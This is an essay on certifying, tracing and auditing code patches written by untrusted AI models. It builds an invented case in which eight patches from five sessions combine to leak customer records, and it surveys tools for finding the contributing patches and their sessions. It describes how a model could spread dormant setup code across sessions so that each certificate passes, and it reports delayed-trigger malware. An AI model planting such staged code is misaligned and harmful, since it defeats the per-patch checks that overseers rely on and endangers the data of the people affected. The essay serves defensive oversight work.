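# Tracing, Revocation and Evidence After Dormant Code From an AI Model Is Activated

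## Certified patches, dormant code and delayed harm

A large codebase grows through patches, which are proposed changes that maintainers accept or reject as a unit. AI models now write many of them. The *code producer* writes a patch, and the *code consumer* checks it and runs the result. A consumer may have good reason to distrust an AI producer, because the model may make mistakes that nobody notices or pursue some goal of its own. The consumer can still use the model's work if every patch comes with a *certificate*, a checkable statement that the patch, applied to a given state of the code, obeys a safety policy under listed assumptions.

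Certificates deal with patches one at a time, but some harm arises only when a patch is combined with a later change. A patch can add dormant code that breaks no rule until another patch or a change of settings activates it. Harm of this kind is called *deferred activation*. By the time it appears, the consumer may have accepted hundreds of patches from dozens of *sessions* (a session is one continuous run of a model, with its own instructions, context and tool calls). Someone then has to determine which of those patches were necessary for the harm, which acceptances to withdraw, and whether the model intended any of it.

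### Accepting code from a producer nobody trusts

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) introduced the standard design for letting an operating-system kernel safely run untrusted machine code inside its own memory. The kernel, as the code's consumer, publishes a safety policy containing rules for permitted operations and an interface that specifies what must be true whenever control passes between its own code and the untrusted code. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it follows the policy. The kernel then runs a small checker on both and loads the program only if the proof is valid.

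A formula called the verification condition links the program to its proof. Either side can compute it mechanically from the code, and if it is provable, the program follows the rules. The producer has to find the proof. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the submitted proof against it, so a proof about some other program is useless. If someone alters the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and in the few cases where it passes, the program is still safe.

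Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take long searches or human help. Necula's checker uses rules so simple that a naive implementation takes a couple of pages of code. The consumer needs to trust only that implementation and the soundness of its own policy. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that a kernel runs on incoming network traffic. His filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in the usual interpreted language because he had written them in hand-tuned assembly code.

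The producer in this scheme need not be human or honest. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the producer is an AI agent that submits a short certificate with each proposed action, and a verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark, tests agents on producing working code and machine-checked proofs across whole repositories.

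The consumer must run the checker itself, because an AI agent's own checks can miss faults. In the project described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude agents wrote about 87,000 lines of Rust for three proof checkers. For every fault the paper discusses, the agent's own checks had passed, and one validator reported full success even though its rules admitted a spurious proof. Independent review and testing found the faults. The checker can fail too. In July 2026, a bug in the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, let a false theorem through (Openwall, 2026).

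### Proofs and signed approvals

In most organisations, a reviewer reads and approves the patch without asking for a proof, and a cryptographic signature records who approved what. People commonly call both proofs and signed approvals "certification", but they give the patch's consumer very different grounds for trusting it.

Necula thought signing was weak because it depends on "personal authority". Trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously, as the maintainer behind the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 did. Anyone can re-run a proof check years later and get the same answer, whoever wrote the proof. With a signed approval, a later reader can re-check only the signature, which does not preserve the reasons the person or model had for approving.

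A proof does not record who produced it or when. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to AI outputs in general and adds a timestamped commitment on an append-only ledger, because a proof alone does not stop a party from later denying what it did.

A reviewer's approval of a theorem can also become out of date while the proof still compiles. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Lean. A function called clamp forces a number into the range between a lower and an upper bound, and reviewers have recorded six approvals and one rejection on theorems in the same file. Someone then rewrites clamp so that it behaves differently only when the lower bound exceeds the upper one. Every proof in the file still compiles, but six of the seven decisions, including the rejection, concern theorems whose meaning depends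 on clamp. Two of those theorems never mention it by name. The paper's tool, also called ProofPatch, sends all six decisions back to the reviewers, who find that all six still stand. An outdated approval may therefore still be correct, but reviewers have to re-examine it to find out. On 229 pairs of successive revisions of Lean's mathematics library, the tool sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated decisions, so the problem is uncommon, though hard to spot by eye.

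A consumer with proofs still needs approvals, because a proof may establish the wrong property. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Ada/SPARK, a language with its own proving tool. Some defects remained, including an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters and a transposed key derivation that passed every proof obligation. Each proof therefore relies on a person's or a model's judgement that the policy and assumptions were right.

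### The form of a certificate

A certificate states that *patch p, applied to state s, satisfies policy P under assumptions A*. The state matters because the same patch can be harmless in one version of the code and dangerous in another. The use of assumptions comes from assume-guarantee reasoning, a branch of verification. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes the claim as a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component of a larger system. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P, but it does not establish that any actual system satisfies A. In the version of the theory that *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses, the component may rely on A at every time step and must deliver its guarantee at each one. The assumption therefore has to hold for as long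 as the code runs, not just when the consumer accepts it.

Every certificate depends on assumptions. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known machine-checked proofs, and *What the Proofs Assume*, a page from the seL4 project, lists what that proof takes for granted, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code and the good behaviour of any device that can write directly to memory. According to the page, readers who worry about the proof should worry about these assumptions instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes the same dependence in its definition of a safe AI system, because the proof it requires holds relative to a mathematical model of the world.

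Verified software can still fail because of the unverified code around it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. None were in the verified protocols, although the team spent more than eight months looking there. The bugs occurred where verified code met unverified code, and they came from false assumptions. One system, for example, assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. More recently, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) described running a verified version of the zlib compression library on a large number of test inputs, which exposed a buffer overflow in the underlying Lean runtime.

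Writing the assumptions down at least lets a consumer inspect them and reject any it finds unacceptable. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, claims this benefit for certificates around language models. The benefit depends on someone rereading the list when it changes. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a theorem meant to establish four requirements for a two-tank controller. In a later version, the proof derived only safety, and the other three requirements had become premises. The theorem was still valid and kept its name and place in the project.

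### Eight patches

In an invented example, a company has a policy, P, that no customer record leaves its network. Over five sessions, an AI model submits eight patches, P1 to P8, and the company accepts each based on a certificate. All eight certificates assume that one settings file lists only internal addresses.

| Patch | Session | What the patch does | Part in the later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
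| P1 | S1 | Unrelated work | None |
| P2 | S1 | Lets a scheduler run jobs named in the settings file | Setup |
| P3 | S2 | Unrelated work | None |
| P4 | S2 | Lets an export routine read its destination from the settings file | Setup |
| P5 | S3 | Deletes an apparently unused check on destinations | Setup |
| P6 | S4 | Builds a report feature on P4 | None, though it needs P4 |
| P7 | S4 | Unrelated work | None |
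| P8 | S5 | Edits only the settings file | Activation |

P8 lists the export routine as a job and gives it an address outside the network. The next time the scheduler runs, it starts the job. The export routine reads the address and, because nothing stops it, sends customer records outside the company. P8 is the *activation patch*, the change that makes the dormant code act. P2, P4 and P5 are *setup patches*. None of them breaks a rule by itself, but the later harm depends on all three.

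P5 deletes a check that had never rejected anything, because the file had never listed an outside address. Under the certificates' assumption, the check was redundant, and the proof that removing it changed nothing was correct. But the check was also the only code that enforced that assumption.

Now for the logic. Let s₁ be the state of the code and its settings after P1, s₂ the state after P2, and so on to s₈. Write A(s) for "in state s the settings file lists internal addresses only", and Safe(s) for "no run of the system in state s sends a customer record outside". Each certificate is then an implication:

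A(s₁) ⇒ Safe(s₁), A(s₂) ⇒ Safe(s₂), …, A(s₈) ⇒ Safe(s₈).

In the first seven states, both halves of the implication are true. In s₈ the file lists an outside address, so A(s₈) is false and the implication is true regardless of its second half. All eight certificates are therefore true, but the final system breaks the policy. No checker made an error, and re-running the eight proofs would reveal no problem.

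The violation shows that A(s₈) is false, provided that A(s₈) ⇒ Safe(s₈) is true. *Extracting Herbrand trees from Coq* (2013) makes the same point about programs that rely on uncertified components: a proof of "U implies V" gives no warranty of V, and when a bug report contradicts V, at least one of the components has failed to meet its specification. If a certificate rests on thirty assumptions instead of one, any of them could have failed.

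Where it can, the company should require every patch to come with a second proof, showing that if the file listed only internal addresses before the patch, it still does afterwards. P8 fails that test. If every patch passes it and the assumption is true at the start, the assumption holds in every later state, and so does the policy. However, the second proof helps only with facts that patches alone can change. An administrator may edit the file by hand, the network team may reassign an internal address to an outside partner, and no patch can come with a proof about the hardware. The consumer will therefore always have to monitor some assumptions.

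Each certificate in the example covers the whole state of the code, and narrower checks can miss more problems. *Verifying Security Policies using Host Attributes* (2016) gives access control lists as an instance of what security researchers call the *composition problem*, because each list can be secure alone while the combination still opens a breach. In *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, Goswami (2026) reports a program from an AI coding agent that passed its local test on all 30 pairs of a state and an event, but failed when the test ran sequences of up to four events. Code review has the same weakness. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that routine coding tasks can add up to a vulnerability that reviewers approve.

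### Code with a date in it

Attackers have already shipped code designed to cause harm later. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, November 2025) describes twelve packages that one account published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Nine were malicious; they worked as advertised but contained about twenty harmful lines among thousands of useful ones. In the database packages, those lines compare the current date with a trigger date. Once that date has passed, each database query has roughly a one in five chance of shutting down the application. The trigger date is 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in others.

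The exception is Sharp7Extend, a package aimed at industrial controllers, which starts shutting programs down as soon as someone installs it and stops on 6 June 2028. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also makes most write commands to the controller fail silently. The nine packages had 9,488 downloads when Pandya reported them, and SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* records their later removal.

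These packages are an easier case than the eight patches in the running example, because each package contains both the harmful code and its trigger, while no single patch contains both. A careful reader of one package could have found both parts, and Pandya's team found them well before the first trigger date, 8 August 2027. The NuGet case does show that a delay of years makes an investigation harder. Pandya thinks it makes tracing nearly impossible, because the developers who installed a package in 2024 will have moved on by 2027. That seems too strong for a company that keeps its version history, because the change that added the package is still on file, though the people who could explain why they accepted it may well be gone.

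In the running example, the company can stop the leak within minutes by undoing P8, but the scheduler, the configurable destination and the missing check all stay in place, so the next careless edit of the settings file could start it again. The company first has to find out which earlier patches the harm depended on, and nothing in the text of P8 points to them. It then has to establish which sessions wrote those patches, which is possible only if someone kept the records. It also has to decide which certificates to revoke, meaning which ones to stop accepting, even though all of them are true and P6, an innocent feature, depends on P4. Finally, it has to consider what the finding implies about the model. Three sessions produced the setup patches, each a plausible piece of ordinary work, and a plan carried across sessions could have left exactly the same code as three unconnected tasks and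 an unlucky edit.

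## Finding the earlier patches that made the harm possible

The company knows about the leak and, from its timing, suspects P8. It now needs the *contributing set*, a smallest set of patches that together produce the violation, so that leaving out any one of them prevents it. Of the eight patches, P2, P4, P5 and P8 make up this set. Programmers can search for it with several methods they developed for ordinary bugs. Some involve reading the code and its history, others rebuilding the program without certain patches and running it. The methods differ a good deal in the resources they require and in how many of the four patches they find.

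### Following lines back through the history

Git, the usual system for storing a codebase and its history, records each accepted change as a *commit*, which corresponds to a patch here. Its blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Blame identifies P8 for the outside address in the settings file, P4 for the line where the export routine reads its destination, and P2 for the code that starts jobs. This takes seconds and needs no test runs. Blame can't identify P5, because P5 deleted the check and those lines are no longer in the file.

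The SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005, uses blame to find the commits that may have introduced a fault. It starts from a commit that repaired the fault, takes the lines that the repair deleted or changed, and runs blame on them in the version just before the repair to list the commits that last touched them. Risse and Böhme (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that this method assumes the lines a repair removes are the lines that introduced the fault.

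In the example, SZZ's result therefore depends on which repair the company writes. If an engineer corrects the address in the settings file, SZZ returns P8. If she makes the export destination fixed again, it returns P4. If she puts the deleted check back, her repair only adds lines, so SZZ has nothing to run blame on and returns an empty list. Even a repair that makes all three changes and also restricts the scheduler would lead only to P2, P4 and P8. SZZ also can't start until somebody has written a repair. Risse and Böhme leave open whether a crash report or a failing test could be used instead.

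*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 15% of roughly 2,100 repairs from the Linux kernel, GitHub projects and Apache projects only added lines. In about 13% of all the repairs, the commit that introduced the bug had touched none of the files that the repair changed, so tracing the history of those files could not have found it.

Blame can also give the wrong commit, since the last change to a line may only have altered its layout. If P7 had re-indented the scheduler, blame would show P7 instead of P2. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, notes this weakness of SZZ and uses another Git command to follow each block of code through its whole history. That helps with P2, but it helps with P5 only if the investigator already knows where the missing code used to be.

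Git can, however, search the history for every commit that added or removed a piece of text. If the repair restores the check under its old name, a search for that name finds both the commit that created the check and P5, which deleted it. Risse and Böhme describe an AI agent doing much the same with a Linux repair that added three lines and deleted none. The agent took a function's name from the commit message, searched for it and found the commit that introduced the function. This kind of search doesn't help someone who doesn't suspect that a check is missing, because they have no name to search for.

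### Slicing backwards from the harmful action

*Backward program slicing* starts from the harm, so the investigator doesn't need a repair to work from. She takes the statement that sent the records and lists every statement that could have affected it, either by supplying its data or by deciding whether it ran. She then does the same for each statement on the list until she finds no new ones. A static slice uses only the program's text, while a dynamic slice uses a recording of one run and keeps only statements that the run executed.

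The statement that sent the records depends on a destination, which comes from a line in P4, and on the scheduler's decision to start the job, which comes from P2. Both lines read the settings file. A slicing tool that analyses only program code stops there, so a person has to examine the file to find P8. The analysis excludes P1, P3 and P7. It also excludes P6, because the report feature uses P4's code without affecting what the export routine does. This identifies three of the four patches with at most one recorded run.

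P5 is missing again because a slice contains only statements in the current program, and the check is no longer one of them. The company can find P5 by slicing older versions too. The sending statement depends on the check in s₄ but not in s₅, so comparing the two slices identifies P5. This is easy with eight patches. With several hundred, routine rewriting will change the slice many times, and most of the differences will be harmless.

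A slice can also include steps that had no effect on the result, because it lists the steps that could have affected it. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) gives the example of a small program that multiplies the whole numbers from 0 to 5. The product is zero after the first step, so the later multiplications don't change it. A slice would still keep them all, since each one writes to the variable that holds the product. Cleve and Zeller instead removed steps from the run and checked the output. This took 176 partial runs and showed that the later multiplications were unnecessary.

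They conclude that "analysis can show the absence of causality, but only testing can show its presence." The claim about testing seems right, but analysis can show the absence of causality only if it covers code that has since been deleted. A slice of the final version alone would have wrongly ruled out P5 as a cause.

### Searching by experiment

To test a version of the system, the company in the example builds it on an isolated machine, fills it with invented customer records, runs the scheduler once and watches for traffic to an outside address. The version fails if a record goes out and passes otherwise.

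A pass means only that this particular run was harmless. After their trigger date, the NuGet database packages have a one in five chance of causing a shutdown on each query, so the test would have to set the machine's clock past that date and run about twenty queries to reduce the chance of missing the fault to about 1%.

*Bisection* needs this test and an ordered list of versions in which the first passes and the last fails. The investigator tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the change from pass to fail, and repeats. Here s₄, s₆ and s₇ all pass, so the search ends at P8 after three tests. With three hundred patches, it would take at most nine tests.

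The result is correct but incomplete. Every version that bisection tries contains all the patches up to some point, so it never tries P8 without P5. Zeller (1999) called the general problem *interference*, where each change works on its own and the failure appears only when they are combined. He added that this often happens when developers merge parallel work, so it is hardly a sign of an attack.

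To find all four patches, the company has to test combinations that never existed in the history. Eight patches give 256 combinations, which a patient team could try, but thirty patches give more than a billion. *Delta debugging*, which Zeller developed, searches these combinations without trying them all. *WDD* (2024), a paper on speeding the method up, lays out its standard algorithm, ddmin, in steps that come to this:

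1. Split the list of suspects into *n* equal parts, starting with *n* = 2, and test each part by itself. If one part fails, keep only that part and start again with *n* = 2.
2. Otherwise, test what remains when each part is left out. If one of these remainders fails, discard the part that was left out, reduce *n* by one and start again.
3. Otherwise, double the number of parts and start again. Stop when every part is a single suspect and nothing more can go.

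Applied to the eight patches, with each combination tested only once, the search goes as follows.

| Suspects | New tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P1 to P8, in halves | 2 | No leak |
| P1 to P8, in quarters | 8 | No leak |
| P1 to P8, one by one | 9 | Leak continues without P1, so P1 goes |
| P2 to P8 | 1 | Leak continues without P3, so P3 goes |
| P2, P4, P5, P6, P7, P8 | 4 | Leak continues without P6, so P6 goes |
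| P2, P4, P5, P7, P8 | 4 | Leak continues without P7, so P7 goes |
| P2, P4, P5, P8 | 4 | Each removal stops the leak |

After 32 tests, the contributing set is {P2, P4, P5, P8}. P5 is the deletion that blame and slicing could not find. Testing it is as easy as testing any other patch, because a version without P5 still has the check.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) traces ddmin on a C program of eight statements. The algorithm needed about 28 tests, including some repeats, to isolate the two statements that mattered.

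### Combinations that do not build

Five of the 32 tests gave no result. P6 uses code from P4, so any version with P6 but without P4 fails to build and can't be tested for the leak. Zeller calls this *inconsistency*, and ddmin handles it with a third outcome, "unresolved", which it does not treat as evidence of failure.

Suppose an investigator takes the final system and removes one patch at a time. Removing P2, P5 or P8 stops the leak. Removing P4 gives an unresolved result, so she can't tell whether P4 mattered until she removes P6 as well. The system then builds and doesn't leak. Removing P6 alone doesn't stop the leak, so P4 must have made the difference.

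With a short list, the investigator can use fewer tests by removing the patches one at a time, from newest to oldest, and putting each back only if its removal stopped the leak. She discards P6 before she reaches P4, so every version builds. She finds the same four patches in eight tests, one per patch. This works as long as adding a patch to a leaking system never hides the leak. Cleve and Zeller call this condition monotony and use it to save tests in ddmin, because once a combination has passed, no smaller combination inside it needs testing. In the example, that cuts ddmin's tests from 32 to 15.

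Delta debugging is useful when there are many candidate patches and only a few made the harm possible. For *n* changes, its ddmin algorithm needs about log₂ *n* tests in the best case and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst, which is 88 for eight patches and 90,900 for three hundred. Cleve and Zeller split a 178,000-line change to the GNU debugger into 8,721 pieces and used delta debugging to search them. Almost every test was unresolved, because a random selection of pieces rarely makes a working program. The search still found the single piece that caused the failure in 470 tests, averaging 190 seconds each, compared with about 76 million tests in the worst case. When they kept pieces from the same function together, the search needed only 97 tests.

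An investigator of AI patches could similarly group each patch with the later patches that need it. This also deals with a less obvious fault in ddmin, which guarantees only that no *single* remaining patch can be removed. If two innocent patches each fail to build without the other, the test is inconclusive when either one is removed, and both can stay in the final set. To rule out every such case by testing alone, the investigator would have to try every smaller combination of the patches in the set. For four patches that is 15 combinations, most of which the search will already have covered, but for twenty it is over a million.

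The contributing set also depends on which version of the code the investigation uses as its baseline. The leak couldn't have happened without the export routine, but the routine isn't a suspect because it was already in the version before P1, which the company chose as its baseline. If the untrusted model had worked on the code for a year before that version, the company would have to move the baseline back, and the contributing set could grow.

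### When two patches would each have been enough

Cleve and Zeller define a cause as "some preceding event without which the effect would not have occurred". Lawyers and philosophers call this the *but-for test*. If each patch's name stands for "this patch is in the system", the example comes down to one formula:

Leak = P2 ∧ P4 ∧ P5 ∧ P8

Removing any one of the four patches would have prevented the leak, so all four pass the test equally. By this test, P8 caused the leak no more than P5 did, even though P8 came last and looks worst.

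The but-for test fails when there is a spare cause. Suppose that P7 was not unrelated work after all. Like P8, it lists the export routine as a job and gives it an outside address, though a different one, and the company puts both patches into service on the same evening. Now either address is enough for a leak:

Leak = P2 ∧ P4 ∧ P5 ∧ (P7 ∨ P8)

P7 and P8 each contain an address the records can be sent to, so removing only one of the patches would not have stopped the leak. Under the but-for test, then, neither patch caused the leak. That can't be right, because nothing would have leaked if both had been removed.

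Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists who study causation, proposed a fix for the but-for test. Roughly, an event counts as a cause if it would pass the test under some change to the other circumstances. The harm must still occur under the changed circumstances when the event is present, so that the change alone doesn't account for the result. For P8, the change is to remove P7. The records then leak with P8 but not without it, so P8 is a cause. Swapping P7 and P8 in this argument shows that P7 is also a cause. P1 is not a cause, because its presence makes no difference whichever other patches are included. In both versions of the example, a patch is a cause exactly when it belongs to at least one contributing set. The variant has two such sets, {P2, P4, P5, P7} and {P2, P4, P5, P8}.

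Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the investigator may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The investigator can't suppose P7 was absent in order to test P8, so she has to remove the two together. P7 and P8 are then each part of one joint cause, while P2, P4 and P5 are still causes by themselves. This version is useful in practice because it shows what the company would have to undo to stop the leak. It could undo P2, P4 or P5 alone, or P7 and P8 together, but undoing only P8 would not stop the leak.

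Delta debugging stops at the first contributing set it finds, so it doesn't show whether there are others. On the variant, ddmin returns the set with P8, while removing patches from newest to oldest returns the set with P7. The order of the tests therefore determines which of the two patches appears not to have contributed.

To guard against this, the company can return to the full system and remove each patch in the set it has found, one at a time, along with anything that depends on it. If the leak persists after one of these removals, there is a second contributing set, and the company has to repeat the search without that patch. In the variant, four extra tests would be enough to expose P7. A large system can have a great many contributing sets, so these tests can't guarantee finding all of them, but skipping the tests would be careless when the result may be used as evidence against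 someone.

### How accurate the tracing tools are

A company with ten thousand patches can't run subset tests on all of them and will want a tool to suggest which ones to test. The published accuracy figures are for SZZ and its successors. *Precision* is the share of a tool's named commits that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct commits that the tool names.

For most of the time since 2005, researchers improved SZZ by filtering its output, for example by ignoring layout changes or keeping only the most recent candidate. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) added a language model that judges the candidates in context, and its precision was between 2.4% and 9.2% higher than that of earlier methods. The tools of 2026 give a language model more freedom. In AgentSZZ, by Lyu and colleagues, a model can call five Git search functions for up to 15 rounds. In Simple-SZZ-Agent, by Risse and Böhme, an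 agent receives every past change to the files that the repair touched and chooses from them. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), Kondo, Kondo and colleagues went furthest, giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a repository, a repair and a short request, but no search method.

| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 Linux repairs (Lyu and colleagues) | Original SZZ | 0.45 | 0.58 |
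| | LLM4SZZ | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| | AgentSZZ | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| About 240 Apache repairs (Lyu and colleagues) | Original SZZ | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | LLM4SZZ | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| | AgentSZZ | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 100 Linux repairs, September 2025 to January 2026 (Risse and Böhme) | Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| | LLM4SZZ | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 79 Java repairs (Kondo and colleagues) | Original SZZ | 0.28 | 0.66 |
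| | Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Claude Code | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 67 of the Java repairs, after corrections (Kondo and colleagues) | Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Claude Code | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The correct answers in these tests come mostly from developers who named the faulty earlier commit in their repairs, and the researchers removed those references before running the tools. Risse and Böhme average the scores of individual repairs, while the other two teams pool all the commits, so small differences between the teams' results mean little. The progress since 2025 is still real, because the model that Risse and Böhme used did as well on 100 recent Linux repairs as on older ones. The recent repairs are all later than the model's training data, so it can't have memorised the developers' answers.

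These figures probably overstate how well the tools would do on the eight patches. Most of the repairs in the tests fix a bug introduced by a single commit. The Apache repairs average about one and a half such commits, and AgentSZZ's recall drops to 0.45 on them, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to its tendency to name only one commit. In the example, a tool that named only P8 would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.25.

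The best scores in the table, 0.94, also exclude known cases of deferred activation, the cases that matter most here. Kondo and colleagues examined 22 repairs where Claude Code and the developers disagreed. In four of them, one commit had introduced a dormant fault and a later one had triggered it by changing how the program used the code. When the team ran the affected code with the same input at each stage, it passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the repair. Sometimes Claude Code chose the earlier commit and the developers the later one, and sometimes the reverse. To compare the tools, the team reasonably dropped these four repairs before calculating the scores, because both answers were defensible. It also dropped eight others that had no single agreed answer or no recoverable one.

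AgentSZZ's instructions contain the same difficulty. They tell the model to check whether the bug would exist without a given commit, which is the but-for test, and to ignore commits that only expose or trigger an existing bug. P8 passes the but-for test and is also a trigger, so a model that followed both instructions would have to find P8 responsible and then exclude it.

Deletions are still hard to trace, even with the newest tools. On repairs that only add lines, AgentSZZ found 64% of the commits that introduced the bug, compared with 41% for LLM4SZZ. AgentSZZ found 37% when that commit lay outside the history of the repaired files. Kondo and colleagues attribute only six of the 22 disagreements to mistakes by Claude Code, and in two of those six the commit it missed had removed a setting. One of the two, a patch of the same kind as P5, had removed timezone settings. Claude Code missed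 it in all three attempts because it stopped at the commit that wrote the code the repair later changed.

A tool's confidence rating does little to help spot such mistakes. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from AgentSZZ and found that it had marked 40 of them as high confidence. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is right either. Claude Code gave the same answer three times for 68 of the 79 Java repairs, and 11 of those 68 answers differed from the developers', although some of the developers' answers were wrong.

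Commit messages are another concern, because the model suspected of writing the patches may have written the messages too. Claude Code usually began by reading a list of them. When Kondo and colleagues deleted every message, it needed a third more commands, but its accuracy fell only slightly and the drop was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about missing messages, but the experiment didn't include misleading ones.

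These tools are still worth using because they are fast and inexpensive. Claude Code took about 50 seconds and cost about 17 cents per attempt, less time than it took to build and test the GNU debugger once in 2000. It makes sense to let an agent suggest suspect patches and then test combinations of them, since only the tests can show that a patch mattered. If all the suspects together don't leak, the agent has missed something, and the company has to widen the search.

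### Comparing each revision with the one before

All these methods start after someone has noticed the harm. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks each revision as it arrives for backdoors, meaning hidden code that gives extra powers to anyone who knows a secret input. Lily runs the new version for ten minutes on automatically varied inputs and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system for each input, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the previous version doesn't produce from the same input.

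The team tested Lily on one backdoored commit from each of 13 open-source programs, running every test 20 times. Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs (90%) and caught each one at least once. In 8,640 runs on 432 safe commits, it raised 17 false alarms (0.2%). Both conditions for an alarm were necessary, since the false-alarm rate on safe commits was 14% with only the first and 10% with only the second.

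Backdoors are rare, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce far more false alarms than true ones, about 22 to one if one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor. A reviewer could probably manage that, because each alarm comes with specific lines to read. In tests on whole releases, some of which differed from the previous release by more than two million lines, Lily narrowed the changes down to about a dozen lines or fewer. It was less accurate at detection in these tests, catching 83% of backdoors and raising false alarms in 4.3% of runs on safe releases.

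An alarm also comes with the input that set off the strange behaviour. This helps with tracing because bisection and delta debugging need a reliable way to reproduce the harm, which an investigator often lacks. Lily doesn't find setup patches. The team planted each backdoor in a single commit, so the 90% doesn't apply to harm that needs four patches from four sessions. At best, comparing neighbouring versions can identify the patch where the behaviour began, as bisection does, which is P8 in the example. Lily also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the code when a project began to use it.

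None of these methods depends on the intent of a patch's author. The subset tests would return P2, P4, P5 and P8 even if four unconnected developers had written them, and honest developers also produce this pattern. In the four disputed Java repairs, one commit introduced a dormant fault and another triggered it, and these repairs came from ordinary open-source projects where nobody suspected an attack. The company can now show that P5 contributed to the leak, but it can't show why the model deleted the check.

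## Linking each patch to the model session that wrote it

The company knows that the leak needed P2, P4, P5 and P8. To learn why the model deleted the check in P5, the company has to trace the patch to session S3, then find out what the model read, what it did and what instructions it had in that session. In the invented example, a table lists the session for every patch. A real company has such a table only if it recorded the session when it accepted each patch, because Git has no field for it.

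The company could ask a human author to explain a patch, but a model's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask", as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out. A new session of the same model could offer an explanation for P5, but it would have no memory of S3 and would be guessing from the code like anyone else. The company therefore depends on a *provenance record*, a stored account of which session, model version, instructions and tool calls produced the patch.

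### What "the author" can mean

"The AI wrote P5" can mean several things, and each needs a different kind of record. Several of these records use a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file. In practice, two different files never have the same hash.

| Layer | What it is | What can identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | A hash of the weight files |
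| Model version | The dated release that a provider offers | The version name that comes back with each answer |
| Deployment | The model with a system prompt, tools and permissions | A hash of the prompt and settings |
| Session | One continuous run of a deployment | An identifier that the surrounding software assigns |
| Sub-agent | A further run that a session starts for part of its task | Its own identifier and its parent's |
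| Human | The person who gave the task | A login and a task ticket |
| Third-party text | Web pages, documentation and messages that the session read | Copies or hashes of that text |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated to it. They warn that confusing these leads to the wrong remedy. For example, a certificate for a running process shows which process is making a request but doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

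Many organisations can't separate the layers. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a service. If S1 to S5 all used one key, the access log would show a single user.

A company that rents a model can't hash its weights, so it has to rely on the provider to report the version. Many coding tools also have an "auto" setting that picks a model for each request, so Kainan and Hershman's record format has one field for the model requested and another for the model that answered.

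Some tools now collect this information. The release notes for Microsoft's widely used code editor, *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), say that the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, now shows the model it used instead of "auto". The editor can also export a trace of each session, with every sub-agent's calls listed under the call that started it. But a company has to switch tracing on, and one that does so only after the leak will have no trace of S3.

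The layers need different repairs. If S3 deleted the check because of an instruction on a web page, the company has to look for other sessions that read the page. If the system prompt included an instruction to remove unused code, any session of that deployment could have made the same mistake, and switching to another model would not help.

### What a commit can show

Every Git commit includes an author's name and email address, which Git normally copies from the settings on the committer's machine. Anyone can enter any name there. A company can require signed commits, but a signature shows only which key was used, and an agent working on a developer's machine may be able to sign with the developer's key.

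Many coding tools also add a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message. The line is ordinary text, and in 2026 a security company relied on one when it blamed an AI tool for a flaw the tool had apparently not written.

On 18 June 2026, the data company Snowflake merged a *pull request*, a set of proposed commits, into one of its public repositories. The change affected an automated job that runs whenever someone opens an issue in the repository on GitHub. It let a stranger run commands by putting them in the issue's title, which the job had previously handled safely. Wiz's automated research tool found the flaw five days later. Wiz reported it to Snowflake, which repaired it the same day (Wiz, 2026).

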